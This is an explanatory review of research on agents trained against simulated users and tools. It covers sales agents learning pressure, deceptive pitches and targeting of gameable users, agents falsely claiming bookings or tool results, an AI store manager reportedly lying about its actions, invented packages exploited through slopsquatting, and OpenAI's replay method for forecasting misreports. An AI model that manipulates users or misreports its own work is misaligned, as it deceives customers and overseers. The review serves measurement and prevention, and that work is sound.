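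Behavior this selective is easy to miss in random transcripts because it is rarely triggered. The assistant trained with 2% gameable users also scored the same as the original model on public tests of flattery and toxic language. A better test runs each conversation twice, changing only what the agent knows about the user, and compares the rates of harmful replies.

Counting only one tactic can also mislead. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking. A developer who counted only false confirmations would have concluded that the filter had worked.

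The researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulated users' instructions, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. They argue that a small minority of real users plausibly behave this way. If so, an assistant trained on real users' ratings could also learn to target them.

### Sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts

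In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the version most of these people preferred. The other also taught it to predict what they thought of each version.

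The trained models usually won more comparisons, and harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The abstract reports a 6.3% rise in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method behind the 14.0% figure, Llama's pitches beat the original model's 55.9% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. If each share is based on the study's 1,024 test products, that is about three more misleading pitches, which could easily be due to chance.

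Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose more, from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is very unlikely to be chance. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. In elections, false claims became more common with both models, rising from 5.08% to 6.41% in Llama's case. The consistent direction is some evidence of a real effect, but most of the individual increases are too small to rely on.

This study included people, but only for the sales task. They chose the trained Llama's pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate with the simulated audience. The improvement in persuasiveness therefore transferred to people, although they were choosing between descriptions, not spending money. But about 97% of the trained model's pitches contained no detected misrepresentation, so this result is weak evidence about whether people reward false claims. Testing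 that would require pairs of pitches that differ only in the false claim. The task also consisted of single messages, so it couldn't produce an agent that keeps pressing after a refusal.

### Newer work on sales agents

By 2026, researchers better understood why simulated customers reward pressure. In new results from the matchmaking conversations, Chen found that simulated customers were realistic when they stood in for people who eventually bought, but far too interested when they stood in for people who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of the sampled messages, while simulated ones resisted in only 13.5%.

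Telling the simulated customer that it may be uninterested or impatient didn't fix this. The instruction cut the average error to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers barely changed because the simulated buyers became too reluctant. An agent trained with this instruction could still learn to press the people least likely to buy, and it might also give up on people who would have bought.

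A developer can also avoid simulated customers altogether. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million real commercial conversations. Part of its training compares two seller messages from similar points in different conversations and favors the one followed by progress, such as a booking, over the one after which the customer stalled or left. Customers who leave therefore count against a tactic, as they rarely do in simulation. But the training can also favor a pushy message that preceded a sale, even if the customer would have bought anyway.

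In a randomized trial on 100 websites, visitors who chatted with Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or leave a qualified inquiry than those who chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2 in the same interface. The vendor ran the trial itself. The main revenue figure is supposed to subtract refunds made up to 30 days after the end of September, but the paper is from October, so it can't include all of them. The trial measured safety by returns, cancellations, unsupported claims and complaints, which would detect pressure only indirectly.

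Tannenbaum also cites SalesLLM, a public sales benchmark. In English, the same models' scores with two different simulated customers correlated at only 0.24. A high score with one simulated customer is therefore weak evidence that a model can sell even to another simulated customer.

### Agents that run real shops

Agents have also managed real businesses, where pushy tactics could appear. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent did not sell aggressively. It lost money, and Anthropic reports that employees goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

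The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. The business became profitable, but The Decoder reports that the agents were still often too friendly and open to manipulation. People in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom quickly manipulated an agent running a vending machine, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

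Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna had a budget of up to $100,000. SFist (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and failed to schedule staff for opening day. Another agent, at a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

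The most serious allegation is in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. According to the entry, Luna made false statements about what it had done in the store and surveilled employees. The summary, which a language model wrote, doesn't mention any pressure on customers.

No source links these agents' tactics to training with a simulated user. Their friendliness could come from the general training that makes assistants agreeable, and Luna's false statements could have many causes. The accounts are also anecdotal, so they can't rule out pushy selling.

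They also don't include a matched comparison with the same models running simulated businesses. That would require running one model in a simulated shop and a real one, with the same instructions, stock and prices, and analyzing both sets of conversations with the same coding scheme. Attributing any difference to simulator training would also require the checkpoint from before that training.

### When people reward the tactic too

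Pressure and flattery may also work on real people. If so, they aren't simulator exploits, and an agent would learn them just as well from a more realistic simulated customer.

Some of the evidence suggests that agents use manipulative tactics learned from simulated people on real ones. In the bargaining experiment, the agent with both reinforcement learning and planning averaged 8.0 points in the deals it reached with people, and its partners averaged 7.1. With failed negotiations counted as zero, the averages were 4.6 for the agent and 4.2 for its partners. The agent had also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to it and then "concede" them, and in one published example this earned it all 10 points against a person. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people giving the feedback.

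Whether a tactic works on people can depend on when its effect is measured. A customer may buy under pressure today and return the product next week, so the tactic looks successful in the sales figures until refunds are counted.

A developer can measure a tactic's effect directly if the deployed agent already presses customers. When a customer first refuses, software randomly either lets the agent repeat its demand or makes it accept the refusal. The effect is the purchase rate after a repeated demand minus the rate after an accepted refusal, excluding refunded purchases. The developer then runs the same trial with simulated customers.

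Suppose simulated customers who first refuse an offer buy 30% of the time if the agent repeats its demand and 10% of the time otherwise, while the rates for real people are 9% and 10%. Repeating the demand adds 20 points in simulation but does not increase sales to real people, so it is an exploit. If the rate for real people were 15% instead of 9%, repeating the demand would add 5 points to real sales, and only the other 15 points of the simulated effect would be an artifact. Reliably detecting a difference between 10% and 15% takes about 700 refusals in each group.

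If the tactic works on real people, improving the simulator won't remove it. The developer has to decide whether to allow such sales and, if not, penalize the tactic in the reward or forbid it.

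## Replacing simulated tools with real services

Simulated tools are easier to replace with real ones than simulated customers are, because the developer doesn't have to recruit anyone. For example, a developer can test whether an agent's habits depend on a simulated payment system by sending the same agent's calls to the real one.

The result depends on whether the agent is tested on a live service, which customers use, or in a sandbox, which is a working program with its own database, cut off from the outside world. A sandbox checks calls and keeps records, but it can differ from the live service. In studies, the term "real environment" often refers to a sandbox.

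### Running the swap

The developer keeps the agent's weights, instructions, tasks and simulated customer the same, and changes only where the tool calls go. One set of runs uses the simulator from training, and the other uses the real service through a test account that holds the same orders and customers. The developer has to reset the account after every conversation, or a refund in one will affect the next. Replaying recorded responses takes fewer resources, but recordings cover only the calls that somebody has already made, and a trained agent's oddest calls are the most likely to be missing.

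As in the cross-simulator test, the version of the agent from just before simulator training should do the same tasks. The table gives invented results for a refund agent, with 500 tasks per column.

| Count | Before training, simulated tools | After training, simulated tools | Before training, real service | After training, real service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, according to the records | 300 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 290 of 500 | 330 of 500 |
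| Invalid calls, out of all calls | 20 of 2,000 | 240 of 2,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 240 of 2,000 |
| Ignored errors, out of calls that returned an error | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 10 of 120 | 40 of 340 |
| False success claims, out of tasks not completed | 40 of 200 | 50 of 100 | 42 of 210 | 85 of 170 |

An invalid call uses a tool, parameter or value that the documentation doesn't allow. An error is ignored if the agent carries on as if the call had worked.

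Training added 100 completed tasks in simulation but only 40 with the real service, so 40% of the gain transferred. It also raised the share of invalid calls from 1% to 12%. The share stayed at 12% with the real service, so the behavior persisted. The simulator accepted these calls, but the real service rejects them, so the trained agent gets 340 errors there.

In this example, the agent ignored 40% of errors in simulation but only 12% with the real service, because 240 of the 340 errors there were rejected parameters and it corrected all of those. It ignored 40 of the other 100 errors, the same rate as in simulation, so the developer has to count each type of error separately. The agent falsely claimed success on half of the incomplete tasks in both settings, up from a fifth before training. It made more of these claims with the real service because more tasks failed there.

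Dip and colleagues found that many services fail silently, so the service's own error messages aren't enough to find invalid calls. A separate program should compare every logged call with the documentation. The same log can also be used to check whether a coding agent calls functions that don't exist.

Real services may also fail too rarely to show how the agent reacts to errors. A small program between the agent and the service can return a genuine error message for a fixed share of calls in both sets of runs. If the trained agent still behaves differently with the real service, the developer can make the simulator more realistic one property at a time, first adding the real error messages and then the real parameter checks, until the difference disappears.

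### Agents whose tools stopped working

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a related sandbox experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about places in Beijing with twelve tools, such as one that finds coordinates and one that calculates distances. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked examples, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and proper formatting. On 880 test questions with working tools, the fine-tuned copy answered 82.3% correctly and the reinforcement-learning copy 91.4%.

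The researchers then broke one tool at a time. The broken tool returned an error, nothing, a notice that a parameter needed a new value, or the name of a different tool to use instead. A spare was available when the agent needed another tool. The researchers scored how quickly the agent adapted as e^−(n−1), where n is the number of its repeated failing attempts. Adapting after one failure scores 1, and adapting after two scores 0.37. The table averages the published results for three tools.

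| What the tool returned | Success, supervised | Success, reinforcement | Adaptation score: untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A normal result, with a spare tool listed | 81.8% | 89.2% | – | – | – |
| "Unavailable" | 55.3% | 67.7% | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Nothing | 55.2% | 62.5% | – | – | – |
| An error naming the replacement tool | 57.3% | 89.1% | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
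| An error giving the new value | 57.6% | 83.7% | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

These success rates cover all 880 questions, many of which did not require the broken tool. Distance questions make up about 28% of the dataset, and the supervised agent's success rate fell 22 points when the distance tool was unavailable, so it probably failed most of the questions that depended on that tool.

The untrained model answered only about 29% of the questions correctly, but it was better than either trained agent at looking for an alternative after a plain error. Training evidently weakened this behavior, which testing only the trained agents would not have shown.

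With the same broken tools and the same replacements available, the reinforcement-trained agent succeeded 89.1% of the time when the error message named the replacement and 67.7% when it said only that the tool was unavailable. A simulator that returns helpful error messages can therefore make an agent look more robust than it will be with a real service that returns only an error code.

The agents also struggled when the tools changed in less visible ways. When the researchers reversed the dependencies between tools and updated the documentation to match, success fell to 39.7% for the supervised agent and 43.6% for the other. Both often followed the order they had learned in training. An agent trained on a mock that requires calls in a different order from the real service could have the same trouble.

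### Made-up answers after a fatal error

In another test, a necessary tool failed and had no backup, so the right response was to say the question couldn't be answered. The untrained model did so in 12.2% of cases and the supervised agent in 0.2%. In one example, the distance tool returned "The tool is not available", but the supervised agent replied that it had used the tool and gave a distance of 10,343.2 meters. This is a fabricated tool result, a false claim that a tool was used or returned something.

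The reinforcement-trained agent usually noticed the error but often answered anyway. In one case it acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then proposed to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters". This reply is more honest than the first because the user can see that the number is a guess. A coder who checked only whether the final answer was wrong would put both replies in the same category.

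Lv and colleagues attribute the guessing to a reward designed on the assumption that every problem has a solution, which gives the agent no reason to decline. They didn't test this by varying the reward, but they did vary the supervised agent's training examples. Adding examples in which a tool failed permanently and the agent declined raised the refusal rate to 99.2%. Adding only examples of recovery from errors raised it to 1.7%, so learning to work around a broken tool evidently didn't teach the agent to decline when it couldn't.

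### The check with a live distance service

To check whether the sandbox had caused these problems, the researchers replaced the distance tool with a driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese map provider. They rebuilt the training and test data from the service's real responses, retrained both agents and repeated the tests.

The same patterns appeared with real services. The reinforcement-trained agent again adapted when the tool's response specified what to change, while the supervised agent tended to continue as planned. Both did worse when the tool returned nothing, and both rarely declined the task after a fatal error.

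The agents had trained on real responses before the test, whereas a pure swap would have connected the sandbox-trained agents to Amap without further training. The check also replaced only one of the twelve tools. It therefore doesn't show that a habit learned in the sandbox persists with a live service.

If made-up tool responses had caused the habits, training on real responses should have prevented them. The habits appeared anyway, so a likelier cause is something the two training sets shared, such as questions that always had an answer. A developer who replaces the simulator with recordings of successful real calls could end up with the same problem.

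### What simulated tools get wrong

The *EnvSimBench* results showed that language models often lose track of data that changes. An agent practising with a simulator built on one may cancel an order and then find it still active, or find a refund that it never issued. Training in these conditions could teach the agent to disregard what a lookup returns.

Simulators also fill gaps with plausible inventions. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, a method in which a language model simulates the tools without access to the real system or its data. In one example, the agent looks up a customer whose profile the simulator doesn't have. Its reasoning includes the fact that the information is missing, but it still makes up an email address, a date of birth and a credit card. This is convenient for training, but a real service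 might have answered that no such customer exists. If lookups rarely fail in simulation, the agent gets little practice handling wrong customer numbers.

Simulated error messages can also be more helpful than real ones. Li and colleagues compared their simulator with OfficeBench, a sandbox of office programs such as a calendar and a spreadsheet. When the agent made a scheduling mistake, the sandbox returned a short, fixed failure message. The simulator's message explained that the meeting overlapped with the lunch break, and the agent corrected the time and earned its reward. The researchers present this as an advantage because the agent learns more from each mistake, but the agent may also come to depend on explanations that the real program doesn't give. That dependence would matter for an agent like the one that did much better when error messages named the replacement tool.

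*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* argues that a simulator needn't be accurate. If an agent is learning to use a weather service, it matters little whether the reported temperature in Seattle is right, as long as the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, and reads the answer correctly. This argument is convincing for values the agent only reads out, but less so for the rules about which calls are valid and what they change, because the agent learns those rules from the simulator's responses.

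In that study, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B simulated the tools, played the user and judged the result. When a stronger model rated 100 of the simulated conversations from 1 to 5, the tools got the lowest rating, 3.77, compared with 4.64 for the users. In a separate test on 410 examples, the judge approved 93% of the correct ones, but 28% of those it approved were wrong according to a rule-based check. The check may have been mistaken about some of these, since the researchers reviewed 20 examples it had marked wrong and found that half were correct.

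### Training on simulated tools and testing elsewhere

Despite these flaws, agents trained on simulated tools often improve on tests that don't use the same simulator. Simia's agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to imitate simulated examples and then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks involving one office program. OpenAI's o4-mini simulated the programs and decided whether the agent had succeeded. In the final test, which used the OfficeBench sandbox, reinforcement learning raised success from 57.8% to 64.7% on tasks with two programs and from 27.3% to 34.5% on tasks with three.

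The same training in the sandbox itself led to 60.8% and 28.6%. The published percentages fit sets of 51 and 55 tasks, so training on the simulator came out ahead by about five tasks in total, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that training on the simulator didn't do noticeably worse.

The agent in the 8-billion-parameter study was the same model as its simulator, so its gains can't have come simply from copying a more capable teacher. After training, its score rose from 39.9% to 46.4% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. Its score also rose from 80.3% to 82.2% on the test's "Live" section, which is named for its user-contributed questions and doesn't use live services. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the agent works in a sandbox with a simulated user. Its score rose by 2.0 points on airline tasks, 2.6 on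 retail and 1.8 on telecom. These gains are weak evidence of improvement because they amount to only one, three and two additional tasks.

The same study trained Qwen3-8B with Simia for comparison, and transfer was uneven. Success on airline tasks rose from 24% to 38%, but retail fell from 43.0% to 35.1% and telecom from 15.8% to 3.5%. The score on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley test fell from 39.9% to 2.0%. A developer who checked only the airline tasks would have missed these declines. However, a competing team ran this comparison, and tool calls written in a format the test doesn't expect could explain part of the Berkeley drop.

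In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the simulator more realistic. They fine-tuned language models on real requests and responses, added stored responses and fixed rules, and used the resulting simulator to train an agent that can call several tools at once. Their 4-billion-parameter agent had the highest average success on two public tests, ToolBench and API-Bank, ahead of systems based on GPT-4.1.

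The names of these tests don't show whether the tools were live. ToolBench began with live interfaces, but many were unstable, and researchers later built a version with stored and simulated responses. Yue and colleagues call live interfaces impractical for training. Their result therefore shows that the agent performs well on established tests, but it can't count as evidence about live services.

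ZeroSearch comes closest to a live test. Its agents practise with a language model that writes search results, then use a real search engine. According to *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, agents trained with a 7-billion-parameter search simulator did about as well as agents trained with real search, and a 14-billion-parameter simulator could do better. This result may not carry over to payments or bookings. Search accepts almost any text as a query and changes no records, so an agent has little opportunity to learn to make invalid calls or to claim actions that never happened.

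### What average success can miss

An agent that scores well in a sandbox that strictly checks its calls probably makes few invalid calls that it can't recover from, because those would lower its score. It might still make calls that the sandbox accepts but the live service rejects. It could also make the same invalid call in every task and correct it each time.

Success rates are much less informative about false reports. A test that compares the final database with the correct one gives a zero both to an agent that admits a refund failed and to one that claims the money is on its way. Suppose training raises success from 60% to 70% when the tools work, but also teaches the agent to claim success after every failed call. If a tool fails in 2% of tasks and those tasks can't be completed, overall success rises from 58.8% to 68.6%, exactly as it would if training had taught the agent to admit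 every failure.

Poor transfer is just as ambiguous. The Simia-trained agent's collapse on the Berkeley test could be due to an exploit, an unfamiliar format or skills lost during training, and the scores don't show which. Researchers could use the logged calls to tell these causes apart. An exploit would appear as a specific action, such as passing a parameter that only the simulator accepted, while a format problem would appear as calls that the test couldn't parse.

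## Coding agents that call packages, endpoints and parameters that do not exist

Invalid calls are easier to count in programming than in customer service, because a program can check whether a package, endpoint or parameter exists. Coding agents run the software they write, so they also get error messages for many of their mistakes. But some invented calls produce no error message and can end up in the finished software.

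### Four errors and how real systems answer

A package is ready-made software that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that are not in any registry. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives the example of "@opentelemetry/auto", which Claude Haiku 4.5 included in a monitoring program. When a program requests this package, npm returns a 404 ("not found") error and the installation fails.

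An endpoint is an address where a service accepts one kind of request. If a shop's order system accepts refunds at "/refunds" but the agent sends one to "/orders/refund", which doesn't exist, the system would normally return a 404 (not found) error.

Agents also invent parameters and their values. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), a study of code for recently changed libraries, gives an example in which a model wrote code that called the scientific library SciPy with a rule named "genz-malek" instead of the real "genz-malik". The misspelled line is valid Python, so SciPy raises an error only when the line runs.

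Other calls were valid once. Java programs could import javax.xml.bind without installing anything until Java 11 removed it. An agent that still does this gets a "package does not exist" error from the compiler. The agent has followed out-of-date examples rather than invented the package.

Published error categories don't always match these distinctions. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, counts a made-up ID or timestamp as a "parameter hallucination", even if the parameter itself exists. Rates from different studies may therefore measure different things.

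### Invented calls in earlier models

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues gave programming questions to 16 models and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from the installation commands and also asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% didn't exist in the registries. The rate was 21.7% for the open models and 5.2% for the commercial ones, which were all versions of GPT.

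Many of the invented names recurred when the prompt was repeated. The researchers reran each of 500 prompts that had produced an invented name ten times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Of the names invented by the 16 models, 81% were unique to the model that produced them.

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each stop just before a call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. The model writes the call, and a program checks whether it fits a stand-in function that has the documented parameters and is in effect a strict mock.

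GPT-4o wrote a valid call 93.7% of the time for functions that appear more than 100 times in a large collection of public code, but only 38.6% of the time for functions that appear at most ten times. The other 61.4% included real functions that were wrong for the task as well as invented ones.

Adding the correct documentation entry to the prompt raised the small model StarCoder2-3B from 41.8% valid calls to 87.1%. Jain and colleagues also tried a search that found the right entry only half the time. With this search, GPT-4o improved to 47.9% on rare functions but fell to 54.6% on common ones. The best results came from searching only when the model named a nonexistent function or had low confidence in the name. GPT-4o then reached 55.4% on rare functions and 94.2% on common ones.

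### Current models and agents

In April 2026, Churilov put Spracklen and colleagues' questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and collected 199,840 answers. In November he checked the package names against the live registries, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as invented if it hadn't existed when the model wrote it.

Invented names made up between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was at 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this group. The best model in the 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%, which suggests that the best models have improved little. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names only from the models' answers, while the earlier study also asked models to list packages. The newer models may also have seen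 the questions in training.

These counts depend heavily on what qualifies as an invention. For example, a Python program that uses the package PyYAML contains the line "import yaml", and a naive check would look for a package called "yaml". Churilov's earlier versions made this kind of mistake, and correcting it and several others lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% in Python for eight models, some of them very small. Counting Python's built-in modules as inventions would have raised the figure to 32.3%. Giving the models retrieved information lowered the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%.

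None of these studies let the models run their code, and there is less evidence about agents that can. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, an undated report from a security vendor, compares plain models with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, which between them can search the web, run tests and query registries. The coding agents invented about half as many packages as the plain models, and Cursor, which was connected to three live lookup services, invented the fewest.

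But TrendAI ran the agents on only ten of its 100 tasks, the ones where the plain models had invented the most. Some of the improvement it reported could be due to this selection, since 39% of the invented names in the reruns by Spracklen and colleagues never reappeared.

Agents working on existing projects also have fewer chances to invent a package. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes proposed by agents. Of these, 29.5% imported libraries, but only 1.3%, or about 350, added a new dependency to the project. A rate of 4% per package mention is therefore not a rate per task. The figures for new dependencies come from finished proposals, so they don't count any invented names an agent tried and dropped along the way.

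### Errors that an agent can correct

A failed installation is hard to miss. The agent reads that the package doesn't exist, searches for the right one, installs it and continues. As with the invented train-booking parameter, the correction lasts only for that task.

A developer should count invented calls both in the agent's attempts and in the code it delivers. Suppose an agent tries to install an invented package in 4% of tasks and corrects itself in 95% of those. Across 100,000 tasks, the logs would show 4,000 failed attempts, but only 200 of the delivered programs would contain the error. Counting only the delivered programs would make the behavior seem almost to have disappeared.

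Whether the agent recovers depends on the information in the error message. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) argues that agents often respond to generic error codes by guessing until they give up. The problem is worst when the service enforces a company's internal rule, which the model can't have learned from public text. Consistent with this argument, Lv and colleagues' agent recovered far more often when the error named a replacement tool.

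Documentation can prevent some of these errors before the first call. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, the share of programs that ran was 57% higher when models received structured documentation as well as a description of the library's changes, rather than the description alone. Among programs that adopted a change but failed to run, 26.6% of the failures came from wrong parameters and 16% from behavior the library didn't have.

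An agent can learn from an error only if it runs the faulty code. If a program issues refunds only on the live system, a call to a nonexistent refund endpoint may go unnoticed until the first customer requests a refund.

### Errors that stay hidden

| Hidden error | What the agent sees | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The service ignores an invented parameter | A normal result | Compare each call with the documentation |
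| Fallback code hides a failed call | A plausible value | Log every error the program catches |
| A mock accepts an invented call | Passing tests | Run the code against a sandbox of the real service |
| Somebody has registered the invented package | A successful installation | Allow only packages that a person has approved |

A nonexistent parameter can easily go unnoticed. JavaScript's standard function for web requests, fetch, has no timeout option, so it ignores "timeout: 5000", even though the setting looks like a five-second limit. The program works normally until a server stops responding, and then it keeps waiting. Dip and colleagues found research services that likewise ignored misnamed filters without reporting an error.

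Fallback code can hide a clear error. Suppose an agent writes a function that gets exchange rates from an invented endpoint. The service returns a 404, but the function catches the error and returns a stored rate. The program keeps running, and a test that checks only for a number will pass. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-written code, argues that quiet failures like this are typical of such code, and lists swallowed errors, optimistic return values and tests that cover only the successful case. Rewarding an agent for passing tests could encourage this behavior, because a crash fails the test while a substitute value may pass.

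Python's standard mock object accepts any function name and any parameter unless the programmer ties it to the real interface. If an agent invents a call and tests it with such a mock, the test passes.

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. This difference isn't clear evidence that agents overuse mocks, because agents may have worked on different kinds of code, and some of the other commits may contain unlabelled AI-written code.

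The study also counted mocks in test files, where they are often appropriate. A mock left in the delivered product is more serious. For instance, if a payment function always returned "success", customers would see that they had paid when no money had moved. The 36% figure does not measure how often mocks are left in delivered products.

Hidden mistakes can also affect later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. They did nearly as well starting from agent-written code that the researchers had verified as from human code, so the researchers attribute the failures to mistakes that the agents didn't notice. Agents asked to review code could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code. The result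 covers programming mistakes in general, of which invented calls are only one kind.

### When somebody registers an invented name

If a stranger registers a package name that a coding agent invented, installing the package succeeds instead of producing an error and can run the stranger's code on the developer's computer. Security researchers call the malicious use of such names slopsquatting.

Some of the known registrations were harmless. The researcher Bar Lanyado registered "huggingface-cli", a name models had invented. According to the security company Aikido, the package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects. People can therefore spread a name that a model invented.

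Agents can also spread a made-up package name. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered "react-codeshift", apparently a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) traces the name to a single commit of AI-written agent instructions that no human had reviewed. The name spread to 237 repositories through copies of the project, and agents were still trying to install it every day.

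Malicious packages are harder to link to AI. The npm package "unused-imports" contained malware, and its name is easily confused with the real "eslint-plugin-unused-imports". DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* reports that it still had 233 downloads a week in February 2026, after npm had placed it under a security hold. Those downloads may come from AI recommendations or from older projects that still list the package.

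In Churilov's registry checks, 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) were registered within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test, though the registries had since removed it.

Churilov had accidentally made a list of 104 of the invented names public for those six months. Only one of them was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. But the main comparison was too small to reliably detect a rise from 1% unless it reached about 10.5%, so it doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe.

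If agents invented a package in 4% of tasks and someone had registered 1% of those names, agents would install an unknown package in about 40 of every 100,000 tasks. Checking that the package exists wouldn't prevent these installs, because the names would already be registered.

### Is a permissive mock to blame?

Models can invent calls without training on simulated tools. StarCoder2-15B, for example, learned to predict code from public repositories. In CloudAPIBench, it wrote valid calls for 88.8% of common functions but 24.7% of rare ones. This difference suggests that the invalid calls come from gaps in what the model learned from public code.

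The names that different models share also suggest that the inventions come from public text. All five of Churilov's models, from four companies, invented the same 104 packages, which a flaw in one company's mock can't easily explain. Churilov suggests that tutorials using informal names, and naming conventions that models apply too widely, could lead them all to the same names. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the invented Python packages were real JavaScript packages, so models also mix up languages, but the researchers leave the underlying cause open.

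This evidence shows that the error can occur without a mock, but a permissive mock could still make it more frequent. To measure that effect, a developer could train the same model twice on the same tasks with the same reward, once against a mock that rejects undocumented endpoints and parameters and once against a mock that accepts them. They would then test both versions and the original model against a strict sandbox of the real service, counting invalid calls before any correction.

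Suppose 2% of the original model's calls are invalid, compared with 6% after training on the permissive mock and 1% after training on the strict one. The choice of mock then makes a difference of five percentage points. Comparing the permissive version only with the original would show a difference of four points and miss the improvement from strict training.

Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes roughly 2,300 calls per version, or more if calls within the same task tend to share errors. The developer should also repeat the training several times with each mock, because two runs can differ by chance. The developer could train another version on a mock that accepts invalid calls but subtracts points for them. The results would show whether the agent needs to see the error message to learn to avoid invalid calls, or whether losing the reward is enough.

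It isn't clear that anyone has run this comparison, although several teams have built strict simulators. *SynthTools* (2025), *Gecko* (2026) and *Simulate to Generalize* all check a call's parameters before generating a response. *Simulate to Generalize* mainly reports that fine-tuning on its 13,500 simulated examples improved models on two unfamiliar benchmarks. That shows the whole method works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting bad calls.

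A strict simulator can also reject valid calls. *Firefly* (2026) answers calls from a store of real responses and returns an error when no stored call matches, even if the call is valid. This keeps invented data out of training, but an agent could learn to avoid calls that would work on the real service.

Without the full comparison, the best clue that an agent learned an error from a mock service is a call that works only because of a bug in that mock. Mock services do have bugs. *ClawsBench*, for example, describes 11 recurring kinds that were found and fixed in its own mocks. Public text could explain why an agent misremembers a common parameter, but it is a less likely source for a call that depends on one mock's bug. If the agent began making that call only after training on the mock, the mock would be the likely source.

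## Measuring how often deployed assistants misreport their tool use

Experiments with broken tools show that an agent can misreport what its tools did, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI has counted such misreports in real ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI also tested whether a developer can predict the counts before releasing a model. OpenAI announced the method in June 2026.

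### Replaying real conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, reuses real conversations instead of having a model play the user. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to production as possible.
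3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind, have another model grade the replies, and use the share it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results.

For example, the researchers forecast GPT-5.4's behavior by having it continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2. They studied only the "Thinking" versions of these models, which write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. The grader, GPT-5, reads both the reasoning and the reply to look for misreporting.

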